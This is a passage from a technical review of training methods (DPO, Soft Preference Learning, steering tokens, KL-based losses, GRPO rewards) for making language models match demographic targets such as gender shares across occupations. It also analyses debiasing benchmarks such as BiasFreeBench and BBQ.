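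Another possible explanation is that the model stopped giving either answer. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so if training cut both "male" and "female" from 50% to 0.1%, the loss would not change. Fisch and colleagues show that a model can reach the lowest loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses absent from the training data. This would explain why all eight scores are exactly 0.500. However, models trained the same way on real-world targets evidently still named genders, and there is no obvious reason why an even target alone would stop them.

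Random drift is a third possibility. The labels balance over the whole dataset, but with four pairs in a batch, about five batches in eight lean toward one gender. DPO corrects the resulting errors only weakly. Suppose the reference model is evenly split and the trained model has drifted to 92% "male". With β = 0.1, a pair preferring "female" pushes the log-odds back by 0.056 and a pair preferring "male" pushes them further out by 0.044, for an average correction of 0.006. The average correction in IFT is 0.42, which is about seven times as strong as DPO's when each is measured relative to the random variation between examples.

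Some of Jiang and colleagues' other results look like drift. When they used DPO as the preference part of their steering-token method, the errors on four tests with an even gender split as the target were 0.10, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.50. KTO, a related preference loss, had an error of 0.50 on one of those tests when they used it without the term that calibrates the steering tokens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where trained models often settle on a few solutions although others earn the same reward. But drift alone should have left some of the eight plain DPO runs with errors below 0.500, and all eight reached 0.500.

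The settings probably contributed. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests training methods on number puzzles, found that DPO needed a larger β to be stable and avoid overfitting. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 before choosing one, whereas Jiang and colleagues apparently did not search. On an even target, β doesn't affect the optimum, but it affects how strongly training corrects a model that has moved away from that optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) similarly note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces its limit on distance from the reference model only at the optimum, not during training.

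A different loss might also help. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error so that the odds cannot grow without limit. The limit can still be very high. In the version that Raheja and Pochhi give, a preference of 100% with β = 0.1 raises the log-odds by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000.

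The most plausible explanation is that single labels allow extreme odds and a small β corrects them too little. The reason all eight runs reached the same score is unknown. Reading the models' answers would at least show whether they named one gender or none, and repeating the training with several random seeds and values of β would test the drift explanation.

### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It equals the cross-entropy between the model and the reference, which keeps the model near the reference, minus the model's entropy, which is a measure of how varied its answers are. A single number, β, controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α. For each pair, the loss becomes

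L = −ln σ( α ln(π(a)/π(r)) − β ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(r)) )

and the optimum is

new odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO. With α = 1, the preference odds are no longer raised to a high power, and a small β gives the reference model little influence. For software developers, a reference model that produces 92% men and 8% women, with β = 0.1, would give a trained model that produces 83% men and 17% women, close to the target of 79–21. With an even target, the same reference model and β would give 56% men and 44% women.

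Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a chat dataset and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried. In two-sentence stories about a doctor, DPO tended to repeat the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 added variety but also strings of nonsense, while Soft Preference Learning varied the stories with much less damage to the text. Slocum and colleagues did not test demographic targets.

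The added variety also helped with difficult maths. On the hardest problems in a set of grade-school questions, the new method's success rate was 10% higher than DPO's when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt success rate in 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. On multiple-choice questions, the new method made the model's probabilities a better guide to whether its answers were right, without lowering accuracy.

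The settings that worked well for chat are far from α = 1. Slocum and colleagues use α = 2β in their story examples, and that setting still gives an optimum of 99.96% men for software developers when β = 0.1. They found that quality declined when α was very high, so a general chatbot trained this way would be more varied but still far from the target shares. A model that only has to name a gender might tolerate a higher α, though IFT already aims at the target without needing preference pairs.

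Omura and colleagues made the same change to DPO and confirmed that it controls variety. Their entropy measure was 1.32 for ordinary DPO, 1.72 when they raised the entropy weight by 20% and 0.98 when they lowered it by 20%. They were mainly interested in lowering entropy, and a weight 5% below DPO's raised the score on a programming test from 28.8 to 30.7. Developers who want accurate single answers therefore have a reason to choose less variety than DPO provides, whereas a demographic target requires more.

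### Biases from the reference model

The formula for the optimum also predicts that DPO will preserve any of the reference model's biases that the preference data do not address, because the odds between two answers do not change when the data favour neither.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) looked for inherited bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people. It compared four models, each in four versions: the pretrained base model, the base model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model after DPO, and the SFT model after DPO. The DPO versions were trained with β = 0.1 on preference data meant to make models helpful and harmless.

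Each model continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier labelled the continuations as positive, neutral or negative toward the person. The table shows the percentage of negative continuations for gender minorities minus the percentage for people with binary genders.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO from base | DPO from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
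| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

For all four models, the gap was larger when DPO started from the SFT model than when it started from the base model. The choice of reference matters, although the starting weights changed along with it. Ovalle and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that SFT may do harm because it trains only on the accepted responses, some of which contain offensive material, without the rejected responses for contrast.

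They also report that DPO from the base model significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models. Their figures support this only for the two Pythia models. The change for Llama 7B, from 7.0 to 6.8, is well within the margin of error, and for Llama 13B the gap more than doubled.

Inheritance is therefore only part of the explanation. DPO added about three points to the gap in the SFT versions of Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, although few of the preference examples concerned gender minorities. A keyword search of the three datasets found 1,043, 250 and 12 such examples.

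In a second test, Ovalle and colleagues compared 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences, identical except that one was about a gender minority and the other about a binary gender. Measured by the log ratio used in the DPO loss, DPO had made the sentence about the gender minority relatively more likely in 51% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model. The log ratio subtracts the log-probability that the reference model gave each sentence, so these figures measure bias that training added rather than preserved.

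To measure inheritance, they correlated the reference model's leaning on each pair with the sentence DPO favoured. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.21 for the Llama models and from −0.37 to −0.01 for the Pythia models. Even at the highest Llama correlation, the reference model's leaning accounts for only about 4% of the variation in which sentence DPO favoured.

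## Training objectives that compare whole distributions

Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) trains on single answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers. A target such as a 21% share of women applies to a large set of answers, so no single answer or pair can represent it. Several research groups have therefore put the target distribution into the training objective.

### A required share as a constraint

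Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, state the target as a constraint on the model's output as a whole, for example that 50% of texts mention a female character. Many models could satisfy that constraint, including one that only ever writes the same two sentences. To keep the text fluent, Khalifa and colleagues aim for the model that meets the constraint with the smallest KL divergence from the original. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) illustrates the method with a model that was trained on biographies and should write only about scientists, half of them women.

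The closest model has a simple form:

p(x) ∝ a(x) e^(λφ(x))

Here a(x) is the original model's probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 if a classifier finds a woman in the text and 0 otherwise. For a single yes-or-no feature like this, e^λ is the target odds divided by the current odds. Raising the share of women among software developers from 8% to 21% requires e^λ = (0.21/0.79)/(0.08/0.92) ≈ 3.06. Each text about a woman becomes 3.06 times as likely relative to texts about men, and the mix of texts within each gender stays the same.

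The formula gives relative probabilities for finished texts but no way to generate them token by token, so the method trains a model to imitate p. It samples texts from the current model and weights each one in proportion to how much more likely it is under p than under that model. Training on these weighted samples is in effect IFT on the model's own output. In the first 100 texts, the 8 about women count 3.06 times each and the 92 about men count once each, so women make up 24.5 of 116.5, or 21%, of the total weight.

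A constraint on the overall share of women does not control the share within each occupation. A model that writes 95% of nurses and 5% of electricians as women already meets a 50% target if it writes about both jobs equally often. A separate constraint for each occupation would solve this. The method is also imprecise, because Khalifa and colleagues stop searching for λ once the squared error is below 0.01. With only one constraint, the share can then be off by almost ten percentage points.

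### Choosing the group before writing the text

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO) in *No Preference Left Behind*. GDPO trains a model to write a token for a belief, such as strong agreement with a statement, and then a response that expresses that belief. One part of the loss is the KL divergence between the probabilities of the belief tokens and the shares of people who hold each belief. Another is an ordinary DPO loss on the responses.

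The DPO part works here because both responses in a pair follow the same belief token. Without the token, people who disagree produce contradictory pairs for the same question. Once the text contains "strongly agree", the response that agrees is always the preferred one, so DPO's tendency to amplify a preference does no harm.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on opinions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and on film reviews in which the model chose a rating before writing. The gap between the model's beliefs and the target widened during DPO training and narrowed during GDPO training. They also tracked the reward margin, β times the change in the log-odds of the accepted response against the rejected one. For the least common beliefs, DPO's margin was negative and kept falling, as the formula for DPO's optimum predicts. Under that formula, an answer that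 wins 21% of its pairs has a margin of ln(0.21/0.79) ≈ −1.3.

### Steering tokens

Jiang and colleagues adapted this design to demographic targets. Their steering tokens are "0" and "1" for the two genders, with additional tokens for race and sentiment. For software developers, the training data contain 79 accepted sequences of "0" followed by a male answer for every 21 of "1" followed by a female answer. They pair each accepted sequence with a rejected one that has the other token and the other gender. When there are more than two groups, each remaining group is equally likely to be the rejected one.

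Training starts with two passes of IFT and continues with three passes on the sum of two losses. One is the KL divergence from the target to the model's probabilities for the steering tokens, measured immediately after the request:

L_KL = 0.79 ln(0.79/q₀) + 0.21 ln(0.21/q₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the probabilities of "0" and "1", rescaled to add up to 1. This is the same loss as IFT with target probabilities, applied to one token.

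The KL loss says nothing about the text after the token. For that, Jiang and colleagues add Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference loss named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. DPO scores the difference between two answers, while KTO scores each sequence y, here a token with its answer, separately:

S(y) = σ( β [ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀ ] )

The symbols σ, β, π and π_ref mean the same as in DPO. The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. An accepted sequence adds 1 − S to the loss and a rejected one adds S. Neither can add more than 1, whereas the DPO loss for a badly ranked pair has no upper limit.

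Generation also takes two steps. The model first computes the probabilities of only the steering tokens and draws one token at random. It then adds that token to the request and writes the answer.

### What KTO contributes

It is hard to see how KTO could make the text depend on the token, because every training sequence, accepted or rejected, has a matching token and answer. No example marks a mismatch, such as "0" followed by a female answer, as wrong. GDPO does include such examples, because its rejected response follows the accepted response's token.

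The average loss can be worked out for two genders. Let p be the target share of men, and let S_m and S_f be the scores of the male and female sequences. The male sequence wins a share p of the pairs and loses the rest, so the average loss per pair is

1 − (2p − 1)(S_m − S_f)

With an even target, 2p − 1 is zero and the average loss is 1 whatever the model does, so KTO gives no consistent direction. With a 79–21 target, the loss falls as the male sequence becomes more likely and the female one less likely. KTO alone would therefore lead to collapse.

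The KL loss can easily prevent that. With β = 0.1, KTO's average push on the log-odds of "0" is at most 0.58 × 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.015. The KL loss pushes back by the difference between the token's probability and its target of 79%, so the two balance when "0" has a probability of at most 80.5%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing or replacing them on the two Qwen models. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE).

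| Model | Version | Gender UK, real | Gender UK, even | Gender US, real | Gender US, even | Race, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| | Without KL | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| | Without KTO | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| | DPO instead of KTO | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
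| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Full method | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | Without KL | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | Without KTO | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| | DPO instead of KTO | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Removing the KL loss raised the error in 11 of the 12 tests, which supports the view that this loss accounts for most of the reduction in error. Removing KTO made little difference on the even gender targets but raised the error on every real-world one, by at least 0.10 on three of the four.

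A weaker link between token and text would produce this pattern. Suppose the token is "0", which stands for men, 79% of the time, and the text matches the token 80% of the time. The share of men is then 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20 ≈ 67%, an error of 0.12. With an even target, the mismatches cancel and the share of men stays at 50%, so a good score doesn't show that the text follows the token.

KTO seems to strengthen the link on real-world targets, even though the average loss gives no reason to expect this. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Training on pairs with the same token but different answers, as in GDPO, would teach the link more directly.

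### Swapping in DPO

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the errors of 0.50 with DPO arise because its aggressive ranking of pairs disrupts the probabilities set by the KL loss.

The sizes of the two forces suggest another explanation. If β was again 0.1, one pair can push the log-odds of a steering token by at most 0.1, while the KL loss would push back by almost 0.5 if the model always chose the same token. The token probabilities therefore probably stayed near 50–50, and the text stopped following the tokens. The model may have written the same gender after both tokens, or answers that named no gender. Counting the tokens and the answers separately would show whether this happened.

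### A learned draw or an outside draw

The trained model makes a random draw with roughly the right odds and then writes text to fit the result. A program outside the model can make the same draw with exactly the right odds, but Jiang and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

The omission matters because most of the method's remaining error may come from how the model draws the steering token. In a plot of the male token's probability against the share of male answers for the real-world UK target, the points lay close to the diagonal, so the text mostly followed the token. Yet the method's errors on real-world targets ranged from 0.068 to 0.158, compared with at most 0.04 for a perfect sampler. A useful baseline would keep the trained model but have a program draw the steering token according to the labour statistics. If the text follows the token, this should remove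 most of the difference.

The learned draw is more convenient because the model identifies the occupation in the request and sets suitable odds. However, it requires access to the model's weights and vocabulary, which rules out models offered only through an interface. A draw made outside the model, followed by an ordinary prompt, works with any model.

Combining the two might work better than either alone. The token and the text are separate steps, so a program could override the token probabilities and give the same trained model a new target with each request. Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

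### A KL loss on sentence likelihoods

Shrestha and Srinivasan apply a KL loss without adding any tokens. They estimate a model's gender shares from the likelihood of short sentences such as "This woman works as an electrician" and "My brother wants to become a nurse". Their material combines 6 sentence templates, 11 pairs of gendered words and 225 occupations. For each occupation, the male share is

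Σ e^(−loss of each male sentence) / Σ e^(−loss of each sentence)

Fine-tuning then reduces the KL divergence between these shares and the target. For the even target, every occupation counts equally. For the real-world target, Shrestha and Srinivasan were concerned that the occupations furthest from the target would dominate training. They put the occupations into three groups: at most 30% women, 45% to 55% women, and at least 70% women. Their weighted adaptive loss for each group is

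weight × current loss / (running average of the group's loss + α)

If one group has a typical loss of 0.17 and another 0.002, the division brings both to about 1. The constant α is tiny. The weight is meant to slow learning for groups whose loss varies a lot, but it must have been constant on the Llama models. Its minimum is 0.8 for groups with a high loss and 1.0 for the others, and it rises above that minimum only if the running average exceeds about 0.83. The group averages on the Llama models were at most about 0.2.

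The division itself doesn't seem to help much either. On three older BERT-type models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, the adaptive loss reduced the bias score by 66%, 67% and 60%, compared with 64%, 65% and 61% for a plain KL loss. The adaptive version also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text than the plain version did. On one test corpus, their prediction loss rose by between 17% and 56% with the adaptive version, compared with between 7% and 15% with the plain one. Shrestha and Srinivasan did not repeat the comparison on Llama.

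The table shows the average KL divergence from the real-world target for the two trained Llama models over five training runs. The models were tested on occupations and templates that were not in the training data.

| Occupations | Llama-3.2-3B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 0.199 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Mostly women | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
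| Balanced | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.118 | 0.051 |

The KL divergence fell by 50% to 62% in every row except the balanced group, where it rose but stayed small. For an occupation that is 10% female, a model whose outputs are 50% female has a divergence of about 0.18 by this measure, and a model at 32% has 0.07. Moving from 50% to 32% would therefore cut the divergence by about 62% but close less than half of the gap to the 10% target.

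### Why the same model looks both even and skewed

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly even by Shrestha and Srinivasan's measure. Its divergence from a 50–50 split was 0.0008 over all occupations and 0.002 for male-dominated ones, where the split was about 55–45. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the same model's sampled answers missed an even target by 0.342 on UK occupations and 0.356 on US ones, which corresponds to a typical split of 85–15.

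The main reason is probably that the sentence loss is an average over tokens. Shrestha and Srinivasan describe the loss as reflecting perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, though they don't say outright that the loss is averaged. Averaging shrinks differences between sentences. If a male sentence of eight tokens is 5.7 times as likely as its female counterpart (an 85–15 split), the measure takes the eighth root of 5.7, which gives 1.24, or a 55–45 split.

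The two studies also use different tasks. Shrestha and Srinivasan score the likelihood of finished sentences that already contain a gender, whereas Jiang and colleagues ask a question and let the model answer. A chat model's tendency to repeat one answer may not appear in the likelihood it assigns to a sentence someone else wrote.

Averaging would also change what the training does, because a measured split of 79–21 on eight-token sentences would require actual odds of (79/21)⁸, or about 40,000 to 1. A model could then score perfectly on the real-world target while almost always choosing men. Shrestha and Srinivasan leave open-ended generation for future work, so their reductions of 50% to 62% are not evidence that sampled answers would come closer to the workforce split. Sampling a few hundred answers from the trained models would show which way the shares moved.

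### Rewarding answers that are too rare

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) measure the output distribution during training by sampling from the model. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to the same prompt, gives each one a reward and subtracts the group's average reward from it. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

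In most uses of GRPO, the reward depends on whether an answer is correct. Both "male" and "female" are acceptable here, so Arabi and colleagues reward an answer for being rarer than it should be:

reward = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the target is 79% "male" and 21% "female", and a group of ten answers has nine "male" and one "female". For each "male", eight of the other nine answers are also "male", so its reward is 2 × (0.79 − 0.889) ≈ −0.20. For the "female", none of the other nine match, so its reward is 2 × (0.21 − 0) = 0.42. The group average is about −0.14. Subtracting it leaves about −0.06 for each "male" and +0.56 for the "female", so training makes "female" more likely.

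Each answer's share is calculated from the other answers because including it would push the model to repeat itself. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average reward, the expected update reduces the sum of squared gaps between the model's shares and the target. Subtracting the average adds a small push toward more common answers, which would move the optimum for a 79–21 target to about 79.5–20.5 at their group size of 64.

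A reply that names no gender has a target share of zero, so its reward is never positive. This discourages the model from lowering its error by avoiding the question.

The method needs the rare answer to appear at least once in a group. In a group of 64 "male" answers, every reward is 2 × (0.79 − 1) = −0.42, so subtracting the average leaves zero. A model that answers "female" 8% of the time almost never produces such a group. If it answered "female" only 0.1% of the time, about 94% of groups would contain no "female" answers and provide no training signal. IFT avoids this because its training data supply the missing answers.

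### Why one score for the group fails

If every answer gets the same score, based on how the whole group compares with the target, subtracting the group average cancels the reward. The ten answers above are 90% "male", which is a total variation distance (TV) of 0.11 from the target, so each would get a reward of −0.11. The group average is also −0.11, so subtracting it leaves zero for every answer. In a ten-step trial of this reward, the gradient was zero at every step.

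Arabi and colleagues tried to make the idea work by splitting 256 answers to one prompt into four subgroups, scoring each subgroup and subtracting the average of the four scores. The rewards were no longer all zero, but they were a poor training signal because a "female" answer in a subgroup with too many "male" answers got the same penalty as the "male" ones. On biased coins, the training task most like a two-way gender target, this reward increased the error from 0.361 to 0.440, while the individual rewards reduced it to 0.034.

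These errors are excess TV, the measured TV minus what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The subgroup scores did better on new kinds of distributions, where they removed 25% to 31% of the excess TV, depending on group size. The individual rewards removed 34% to 39% there, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The evidence for individual rewards is therefore much stronger on the kinds of distribution used in training.

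Arabi and colleagues also tested a reward that recorded only whether an answer was too common or too rare, not the size of the gap. It worked about as well except for answers with a target share below about 1.6%, which are too rare to measure properly in a group of 64 answers. With this reward, an answer with a target of 0.1% would keep gaining probability until it reached about 1.1%. The size of the gap would therefore matter if the target were a real-world racial distribution that included very small populations.

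### Accuracy and side effects

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 80 training targets from five families of distributions, including coin flips and several kinds of random whole numbers. Each prompt specified a distribution and asked for one draw. Arabi and colleagues compared their reward with cross-entropy training on the target probabilities. The table includes general ability scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and IFEval, a test of instruction following.

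| Method | Excess TV, training targets | Excess TV, new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.477 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.053 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Individual rewards | 0.101 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The training column leaves out one of the five families, Zipf distributions, which have a long tail of rare outcomes. Cross-entropy fitted the remaining training targets more closely and was more accurate on new settings of the same families (0.094 against 0.161). The individual rewards were slightly better on new families, but most of the error remained with both methods. Choosing the best temperature for each target, with knowledge of the right answer, reduced the untrained model's error only to 0.478.

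The model trained with cross-entropy lost 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval, but much of that may be due to the settings. The cross-entropy run had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and its learning rate was five times that of the run with individual rewards. Arabi and colleagues did not tune it to preserve general ability, and they note that earlier work with the same kind of loss, low-rank adaptation and at most 50 training steps reported little change on a chat benchmark. The losses are more a reason to choose fine-tuning settings carefully than a reason to avoid cross-entropy.

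In the test closest to a demographic target, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on prompts that gave the share of a country's population choosing each answer to a survey question, and on prompts about drawing coloured balls from an urn. On new survey questions, the excess TV fell from 0.26 to 0.03. On the book preferences of demographic groups, which were not part of the training, it fell from 0.48 to 0.15. When the prompts did not state the shares and the model had to infer them, it fell from 0.31 to 0.11. The training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

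None of these tests asked for the gender or race of a worker. But the reward has an advantage for longer texts, because it requires only a label for each finished answer. A second model could label the main character's gender in 64 stories about an electrician, and GRPO could reward the stories about whichever gender was too rare. Arabi and colleagues name free-form text as an important next step, but generating 64 stories for each prompt at every training step would take far more computation than generating one-word answers.

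## When bias is judged one response at a time

The scores so far compare shares across many answers. Other bias tests mark each response as biased or acceptable and report the percentage that pass. Prompting usually beats training on these tests, which is the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found. The main reason is that a model can pass by replying that a question has no answer, and a prompt can elicit that reply much more easily than the right mix of "male" and "female".

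### Eight methods on seven models

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on six open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Its main test uses BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a person who jogs after work shares an office with a person who uses a wheelchair, and the question is who is productive. The test uses only ambiguous questions like this one, where the text doesn't contain the answer. There are 15,678 of them, covering nine kinds of bias.

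The prompt lists the two people and tells the model to choose one. GPT-4o mini then labels the reply as stereotypical (the jogger), anti-stereotypical (the wheelchair user) or "unknown", which includes refusals and answers such as "both". The score is

Bias-Free Score = (anti-stereotypical + unknown answers) / all answers

Four of the methods change only the prompt:

- Self-Awareness adds a warning about the type of bias, such as age bias.
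- Self-Reflection lets the model answer, then tells it to recheck the answer, remove any bias and answer again.
- Self-Help has the model rewrite the question to avoid inviting a biased answer, then uses the new version in a fresh session.
- Step-by-step prompting tells the model to reason about how to avoid stereotypes before it answers.

The other four change the weights:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses 8,497 examples from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes about race, gender, profession and religion. After "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the model learns to continue with a description of a young woman.
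- DPO uses the same examples and adds a rejected continuation, here about an older white man.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to give stereotypical answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.
- Safe RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning that scores helpfulness and harm separately, using its own data.

The table shows the percentage of BBQ answers that counted as free of bias.

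| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B-chat | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52 | 81 | 44 | 54 | 47 | 50 | 47 |
| Self-Awareness | 53 | 92 | 47 | 74 | 57 | 61 | 57 |
| Self-Reflection | 83 | 91 | 58 | 70 | 81 | 91 | 79 |
| Self-Help | 96 | 92 | 81 | 85 | 72 | 78 | 92 |
| Step-by-step | 83 | 93 | 87 | 62 | 96 | 92 | 92 |
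| SFT | 52 | 81 | 44 | 46 | 44 | 40 | – |
| DPO | 59 | 86 | 43 | 61 | 54 | 46 | – |
| Task Vector | 83 | 90 | 65 | 94 | 50 | 47 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 46 | 47 | 39 | 45 | – | – | – |

On Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step prompting raised the score from 44 to 87, while SFT and DPO left it almost unchanged. Prompting scored best on every model except DeepSeek's chat model, where Task Vector reached 94. But on the four models that Xu and colleagues checked, Task Vector lowered accuracy on a reading test by 11 to 23 points, whereas SFT and DPO changed it by less than one point.

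Prompts also did best in the second test, FairMT-Bench, which has 10,195 conversations of five turns each. Three automatic judges voted on whether the model's last reply was biased. Averaged over the six open models, the share of unbiased replies was 72% with no intervention, 96% with step-by-step prompting and 92% with Self-Awareness. SFT reached 75% and DPO 77%. Self-Help also reached only 77%, because rewriting a long conversation sometimes changed its meaning. Compared with Self-Awareness, Self-Help used nearly six times as many tokens on BBQ, and step-by-step prompting used almost twice as many.

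On BBQ, the prompts had the advantage of naming the type of bias each question tested, which an ordinary user could not do. In the conversations, the prompts mentioned only social bias in general and still worked well, so this advantage can't explain the whole result.

### Declining to answer

Xu and colleagues also report how often each model gave each kind of answer. The table shows this for two models. The last column leaves out the "unknown" answers, so an even split would be 50%.

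| Model | Method | Unknown | Anti-stereotypical | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical share of answers that chose a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No intervention | 10.9% | 33.4% | 55.7% | 37% |
| | Step-by-step | 77.6% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 43% |
| | SFT | 10.9% | 33.5% | 55.6% | 38% |
| | DPO | 10.3% | 33.1% | 56.6% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No intervention | 24.6% | 27.8% | 47.6% | 37% |
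| | Step-by-step | 70.3% | 12.6% | 17.2% | 42% |
| | SFT | 12.8% | 39.4% | 47.9% | 45% |
| | DPO | 37.3% | 21.3% | 41.4% | 34% |

Step-by-step prompting worked on Qwen2.5-7B because the model declined to choose in 78% of cases, up from 11%. When it did choose, it still picked the stereotypical answer 57% of the time, down from 63%.

Models can often tell that a question has no answer but don't mention it unless prompted. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), four earlier models ignored the ambiguity in the test sentences 95% of the time but recognised it when explicitly prompted.

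The StereoSet examples don't teach a model to decline, because every accepted continuation makes a claim about somebody. SFT on these examples cut the share of "unknown" answers from 25% to 2% on Qwen3-8B and from 18% to 1% on DeepSeek's chat model. The tasks also differ in form, since the model continues a text in StereoSet but chooses between two people in BBQ.

A simpler explanation for Qwen2.5-7B may be that SFT hardly affected the model, since each of its three shares changed by less than 0.2 points. The learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is low for low-rank adaptation.

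Xu and colleagues suggest that text in the prompt overrides what a model has learned, whereas bias is hard to remove by training because it is spread across the weights. However, training works much better when the examples contain the right answer. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO on BBQ's own gender questions, with "Not answerable" as the preferred answer to the ambiguous ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on new ambiguous gender questions rose from 70% to 89%. The training also included questions that the text does answer, and accuracy on those rose from 87% to 98%.

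The options listed in the prompt also matter a great deal. Paraschou and colleagues listed "Not answerable" alongside the two people. With no additional training, Qwen2.5-7B chose it for 99% of ambiguous gender questions and for 69% of those about age, its worst category. BiasFreeBench left that option out of the prompt, and the same model declined only 11% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but listing the option may help as much as the best of the eight methods.

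### What counts as free of bias

A model that always gave the anti-stereotypical answer, such as "female" whenever it was asked the gender of a software developer, would get a perfect Bias-Free Score. Its error against an even target would be 0.50, which is total collapse. A model that chose each gender half the time would meet the even target but score only 50%. One that matched the real workforce, which is 21% women, would score 21%.

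For Llama, the ranking of DPO and SFT depends on the measure. DPO beat SFT on the Bias-Free Score, 59 to 52. But among the answers that chose a group, SFT came closer to an even split, with 45% anti-stereotypical answers against DPO's 34%, and DPO did slightly worse than no intervention. This comparison is rough because it pools thousands of different questions with one answer to each.

DPO's gain on Llama came entirely from the model declining to answer more often. For unclear reasons, the model gave anti-stereotypical answers less often, even though the training pairs favoured them.

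Prompts can reverse a bias as well as reduce it. After Self-Reflection, GPT-4o mini gave the anti-stereotypical answer 36% of the time and the stereotypical one 21%. BBQ's original bias score subtracts the anti-stereotypical share from the stereotypical share, so zero means no lean. GPT-4o mini scored 26 points with no intervention, −15 with Self-Reflection and 3 with step-by-step prompting.

Xu and colleagues also report a version of their score that gives "unknown" answers half credit, and find that it supports the same conclusions. A score of 50% means no lean, so a higher score isn't always better. On GPT-4o mini, Self-Reflection scores 57% and step-by-step prompting scores 48%, which is closer to neutral.

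A model that declined every question would also get a perfect Bias-Free Score, because the test includes only questions that have no answer. The score therefore misses a drawback of debiasing prompts. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the prompts often led models to answer "Unknown" even when the text contained the answer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that such prompts raised accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on clear ones. A useful test therefore needs both ambiguous and clear questions.

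### Transfer between kinds of bias

Xu and colleagues also trained models on one StereoSet category at a time and tested them on all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. DPO on gender examples alone did about as well as DPO on all four categories, while SFT did best with all four. The gender set had 993 examples, and the mixed set had 8,497.

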